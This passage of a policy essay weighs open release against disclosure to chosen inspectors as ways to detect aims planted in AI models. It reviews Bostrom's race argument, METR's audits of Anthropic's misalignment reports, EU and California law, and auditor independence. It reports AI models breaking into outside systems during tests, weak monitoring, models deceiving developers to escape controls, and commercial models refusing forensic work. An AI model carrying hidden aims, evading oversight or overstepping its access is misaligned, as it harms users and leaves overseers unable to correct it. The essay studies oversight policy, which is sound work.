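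The model assumes that defenders can trust an AI system they receive, so it leaves out a risk posed by hidden aims. Defenders who adopt a system with a planted weakness could end up worse off than those who waited. The ability to audit the system is only one part of b, not identified separately, and its value depends on whether anyone audits the system.

### Bostrom's argument about a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how openness would affect the eventual arrival of AI far more capable than people. He was concerned with how to design such systems to do what their makers intend, and how to ensure that whoever controls them uses them for the common good. By openness he mainly meant publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practical.

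Openness may speed up progress, which would leave less time to solve both problems. Bostrom thinks a little more openness would change the pace only modestly, and he gives much more weight to the effect on competition. If all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the leader.

In a close race, a developer that takes time to make its system safe may lose its lead. Bostrom imagines that making an advanced system safe takes six months of work, which can't begin until the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a two-year lead could do this work and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead would lose the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. Safeguards that make a system slower or less capable create the same problem. As the number of competitors grows, it becomes more likely that at least one will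 go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to stop.

Openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. But openness makes global coordination harder. If some future weapon is cheap to build and very expensive to defend against, the danger grows with the number of people who can build it independently.

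Bostrom argues that openness encourages developers to share code, and that AI systems built from the same code may share the same flaw. This weakens one possible argument for openness, that many AI systems would keep one another in check. His point also applies to planted aims. Several national projects have built on Alibaba's Qwen, and if an early version of Qwen contained a hidden aim, having separate governments behind the projects would offer little protection.

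Openness also lets outsiders help make systems both more powerful and safer, but Bostrom suggests that safety may gain more. Developers get constant feedback on how well a system performs, so they can more easily deceive themselves about its safety than about its abilities. Outsiders may also care more about safety, because everyone shares its benefits while the developer collects most of the profit from better performance.

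Bostrom therefore assesses each kind of openness separately:

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, provided it does not reveal too much else |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally welcome, since it builds trust and favours projects with widely shared aims |
| Current abilities and expected progress | Mixed, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
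| Science and source code | Beneficial in the near term, but may be harmful as advanced AI approaches |

A project could publish its code early and stop when the technology became dangerous. But Bostrom notes that others can't rely on openness as a promise to share the benefits if the developer can withdraw it at any time.

Under this ranking, the openness needed to check for hidden aims is closer to the kinds that Bostrom considers risky. A developer that secretly serves one state can publish an admirable statement of its goals, and outsiders need the data, code and weights to test whether that statement is true. Openness about goals is still useful because it gives inspectors something definite to compare the system with.

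### The race since 2017

Bostrom's six-month example can now be compared with the real gaps between closed and open models. If the leading closed developer stopped work for six months and open developers continued at their current pace, the best open model would overtake it after about four months. In cybersecurity, the best open model would only just have caught up by the end of the six months. Closed competitors would probably overtake the leader sooner.

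Open models are also part of the debate about slowing AI development. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, thinks such models could make the US government question whether to delay American companies by reviewing their models before release. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, describe two open letters from that summer, one of which defended open-weight models. The other, signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, called for control over the pace of AI development and asked the US government to support an international effort. This request fits Bostrom's view that a company in a close race can't safely slow down alone.

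It is less clear how much openness caused the close race. The leading American companies do not publish the weights of their best models, so competitors have caught up partly by other means. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on a stronger model's answers, which would explain why it did well on popular benchmarks but much worse in cybersecurity and mathematics. A developer can train on a model's answers even if its weights are closed. The gap has not narrowed steadily. Epoch AI estimated it at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

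Bostrom was right that computing power would matter more once algorithms spread. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, according to a UN scientific panel quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. All other countries shared the remaining 10%. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, and the weights of K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision, so a small country may be able to download these files but not use them.

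Some developers have also begun to share the kind of safety information that Bostrom favoured sharing. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it tested what would happen if someone retrained them for harmful purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that this could set a precedent for testing open-weight models before release. Moonshot disclosed that its filtering had a modest effect, which is also useful for other developers to know.

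### What release offers in return

One argument for release is that it keeps a few companies from holding too much power. If only they have the best models, they can raise prices, withdraw a service or refuse a customer, and a hidden aim in one of their models could reach millions of people who have no independent alternative. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Mistral, France's leading AI developer, presents its open-weight models as a way for the country to gain sovereignty in AI.

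In September 2026 the Open Source Initiative joined the Open Forum for AI, a group led by Carnegie Mellon University, in supporting calls for the United States to develop more open models. The Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) argues that open models promote competition by giving users local control and lowering costs. AISI's figures support the claim about cost. At advertised prices, a long cybersecurity test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

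Defenders sometimes need a model that nobody else controls. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later revealed that its models were responsible. Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. Commey recounts that commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. This is one case, and the providers could have solved the problem by giving verified investigators emergency access, which Hugging Face did not have at the time.

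Both open and closed developers have commercial reasons for their positions. Commey notes that a closed developer earns subscription revenue from restricting its model whether or not this improves security, while an open developer can gain users and leave others to bear the harm from misuse. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in warning about GLM-5.3, but its main comparison is still informative. GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on a test involving the Chrome browser, and Anthropic's own Mythos Preview did so in 56.

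Independent research is the benefit of full release most relevant to hidden aims. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on open weights for some of its work, and many of the auditing experiments on planted behaviours would have been impossible without them. Researchers can do much of this work on year-old models, whose release adds little to what attackers already have. But to find out whether today's best closed model has a hidden aim, they need access to that model.

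## Disclosure to inspectors instead of the public

A developer can let outsiders examine a closed model without giving everyone a copy. The usual compromise is to publish the developer's aims, the rules its model should follow, its safety methods and its test results, but show the weights, training data and logs only to chosen inspectors. This avoids most of the risks of full release, because inspectors can examine the files on the developer's machines without taking copies.

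Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, suggested that a developer publish the code that defines a system's objective but withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it, so the public could judge the goal without being able to build the system. The published code would reveal less about the aims of a language model, which depend mostly on its training data. Krakovna also warned that it is hard to verify how much a company is sharing. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, were more concerned with competition, which can tempt companies to spend too little on safety. They recommended opening more of the companies' work to "appropriate oversight", partly so that rivals could trust one another to be careful.

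In the railway case, the consortium could have let one specialist from each member country read the examples without breaching the contractor's confidentiality clause. Five foreign readers would then have seen the material that volunteers could not find by searching the public data.

### Forms of limited disclosure

A behaviour specification is a public document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. One rule in OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, is that a model must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Such a rule makes a planted aim easier to recognise. If the railway consortium had promised in writing that a bidder's nationality would never affect a score, inspectors could test for neutral treatment without first arguing about what it means.

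OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether models follow the Model Spec, and acknowledges that nobody can test every situation and that models may notice they are being tested. OpenAI also writes both the rules and the tests. A developer can change its rules, too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic can rewrite its published safety policy at any time, so readers have to rely on trust.

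With staged release, a developer gives a model to selected users first. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to a limited set of partners until June, according to a statement by Amodei that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The partners used them to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. During such a period, the developer can still correct the model or withdraw it from all its users. But people looking for bugs in a browser are unlikely to notice whom the model's advice favours, so a developer would have to invite some users to look for that.

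NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is creating for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, is at the third. Since October, six of its staff have had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

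Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. The architecture matters little in a search for hidden aims, because the same design can be trained to serve anyone. Training data matters far more and isn't excluded, but METR's access to it presumably depends on how much Anthropic's risk teams can see.

Cryptographic proofs can remove some of the need to trust auditors. A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, or a certificate like the one in *Training Witnesses*, to back a claim about confidential data, but someone still has to decide which claims to test.

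| Form | Who sees what | Conditions it helps to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification | Everyone sees the rules | A planted aim is detectable |
| Staged release | Selected users try the model first | Someone can act on what they find |
| Outside audit | Reviewers see internal records, and sometimes data and weights | The record is complete and true, and a planted aim is detectable |
| Regulator's access | Officials or their experts see documents, code and the model | The same three, and someone can act |
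| Proof without disclosure | Anyone can check the proof | The record is true, and the system in use is the approved one |

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review, which they call "relatively lightweight", only on the internal version of the report, which includes material that Anthropic withheld from the public.

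Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples in the withheld material, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

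That last finding is good evidence that disclosure to inspectors can work. People who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring and could not have discovered this themselves. METR corrected the impression without publishing the examples. But its readers cannot judge how serious the examples were, and METR could not check whether Anthropic had also left examples out of the internal version. METR therefore tested the company's reasoning much more thoroughly than the underlying record.

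Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A veto can still mislead the public when a company uses it selectively. Suppose reviewers write 20 reports, five of them unfavourable, and the company blocks four of those five. The public then sees 16 reports, of which one (6%) is unfavourable, compared with 25% of the reports written. Under the agreement announced in October, Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings.

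Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses something close to a hidden aim in its claim that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. The section on that claim is less than a page long, while the case that severe misalignment has not arisen unnoticed takes about 12 pages. A short argument can be sound, but this one concerns what people with access to the training might do, and the company that employs many of them wrote it.

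METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the use of AI to speed up AI research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive internal data as well as the private version of the report. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the work took about 11 weeks and included interviews with staff. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

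Preparing for inspectors can also make a company's record more complete. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to hand over to METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

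### What the law requires

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation must cover what the model is designed to optimise for and where its data came from, both of which would help in a search for hidden aims.

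Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but they do not have to publish the training data. The exemption lets a provider give regulators less information about the data without giving the public more than the summary every provider must publish.

The exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations at six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments. For the larger Apertus model this gives

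6 × 70,000,000,000 × 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

A railway model of that size, released under an open licence, would probably qualify for the exemption. Providers of models above the threshold must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. It can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

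None of this obliges anyone to look for an aim the developer has planted. Article 5 of the Act bans systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. Some systems with hidden aims would break that rule, but a ban only helps once somebody has found the behaviour. The Act also does not require a check on whether the Commission or a member state has influenced a model, and it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

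California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 16 times the estimate for Apertus's training. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. They must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

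Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its own developer to escape the developer's controls, but that category would not cover a model that deceived users on the developer's behalf. Large developers must also explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders or outsiders. This requirement comes closest to a duty to guard against planted aims, but a change ordered by the chief executive might well count as authorised.

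The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge doesn't specify what they must look for. The companies could ask their auditors to search for secret loyalties, but an auditor working under an accord with the US government would have little encouragement to look for loyalties to that government.

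### Whether the inspectors can be trusted

The main objection to limited disclosure is that the public still has to trust that the inspectors are competent, honest and free to report what they find, even though it no longer has to take the developer's word.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, is not a meaningful check on the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It takes no payment from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a great deal of money. Anthropic could also end the arrangement whenever it liked, which a bank cannot do with its regulator.

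METR's criticism of Anthropic's report is evidence that these ties have not made METR a mouthpiece. But it is easier to tell friends that their safety argument is weak than to accuse one of them of secretly training a model to serve the company. Gyges's point about dismissal is also hard to answer while the arrangement remains voluntary. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to propose ways for governments to support such evaluators, including their funding and independence, by 15 December.

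Government inspectors would be harder to dismiss, but they may have aims of their own. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that teams from the US intelligence agencies test AI companies' security by trying to break in. The agencies have the skills for this, but they would also learn how to get into the systems where companies train their models. The National Security Agency's part in Dual EC shows why other countries might worry about how an agency would use that knowledge.

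One remedy is to appoint inspectors from several rival countries. An American team has little reason to conceal a loyalty to Beijing, and a Chinese team has little reason to conceal one to Washington. The difficulty is that each additional team could also leak what it sees. If each of five teams has a 5% chance of leaking the files, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵ ≈ 23%

That would be a serious drawback if the material were the weights of a dangerous model, but not if it were a few thousand tender assessments. A developer could let rival teams read the post-training data freely, but keep the weights and run the teams' tests on them itself. The teams would also need a common method. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes, says that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to the weights.

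Whistleblowers can reveal what a company keeps from its inspectors. Planting an aim usually takes an insider, and colleagues may notice an unexplained dataset or an order to skip a review. The California law forbids developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer who noticed that the railway examples were slanted would probably not qualify, and the slant would be far from a catastrophe as the law defines it, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The EU's general whistleblower protections also cover people who report breaches of the AI Act, but favouring one country's signals might not be a breach.

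Without such protection, people may feel they have to resign before they can speak, and those who resign lose access to the evidence. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company in 2026 and then publicly criticised its safety culture, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

Inspectors and developers can also publicly explain why they withhold information. METR now states whether a company has made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions except where noted. The California law requires developers to describe and justify redactions in the documents they must publish, as far as they can without revealing the redacted information, and to keep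 the full text for five years.

Anthropic redacted much of METR's work on the speed of the company's research. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work". McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a company with something to hide could also give them.

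METR may publicly dispute a redaction, but Anthropic decides whether the material falls into a protected category. An arbitrator both sides had accepted in advance could read the passage and settle the dispute. In the railway case, the contractor could then keep its clients' names secret, but country A could not use the confidentiality clause to suppress an inspector's finding that the examples were unfair to foreign bidders.
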